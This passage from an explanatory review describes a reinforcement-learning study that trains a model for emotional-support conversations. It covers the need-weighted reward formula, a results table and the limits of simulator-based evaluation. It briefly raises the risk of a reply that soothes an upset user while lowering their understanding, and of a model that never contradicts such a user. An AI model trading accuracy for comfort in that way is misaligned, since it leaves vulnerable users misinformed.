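The most relevant result for conversational traits comes from emotional support, where a user may need comfort at first and practical guidance later. Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a simulated user whose needs changed during the conversation. The reward for a reply was:

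$$
r =
\begin{cases}
w\,\Delta_e + (1-w)\,\Delta_c & \text{if } \Delta_e \Delta_c \ge 0\\
0.5\,\Delta_e + 0.5\,\Delta_c & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

- Δ_e is the change in the simulated user's emotional state over the next few turns.
- Δ_c is the change in how well the user understands and can deal with the problem.
- w is the current weight on comfort. It is high when the user is very agitated or very withdrawn, and low in between, when people are more open to guidance.

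The second line limits how far comfort can make up for harm. Suppose a soothing reply raises a very upset user's emotional score by 20 points but lowers their understanding by 10. With w at 0.9, the first line would give a reward of 17, while equal weights would give 5.

| Training | Emotional score | Understanding score |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 61.1 | 56.7 |
| Earlier method that rewards only emotional relief | 74.0 | 59.8 |
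| Both rewards, always weighted equally | 83.9 | 65.1 |
| Both rewards, weighted by current need | 88.9 | 69.3 |

On this test, weighting by need improved both scores over equal weights, without lowering one to raise the other. But comfort and guidance may not have conflicted much in the first place. Even the method that rewarded only emotional relief raised the understanding score slightly, and among the fixed weights Bo and colleagues compared, putting all the weight on emotional relief worked best.

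These scores came from the same simulator that supplied the rewards, so they favour models trained on it. But the gains extended to a separate set of counselling dialogues, where the rating for guidance rose from 2.4 to 3.0 out of 5 and the rating for empathy from 1.8 to 2.4. Four human annotators also preferred the new model's conversations to the earlier method's on most criteria. None of these measures tests whether the model would contradict an upset user or return to a subject the user wanted to drop, the situations where polish and persistence are most likely to conflict.
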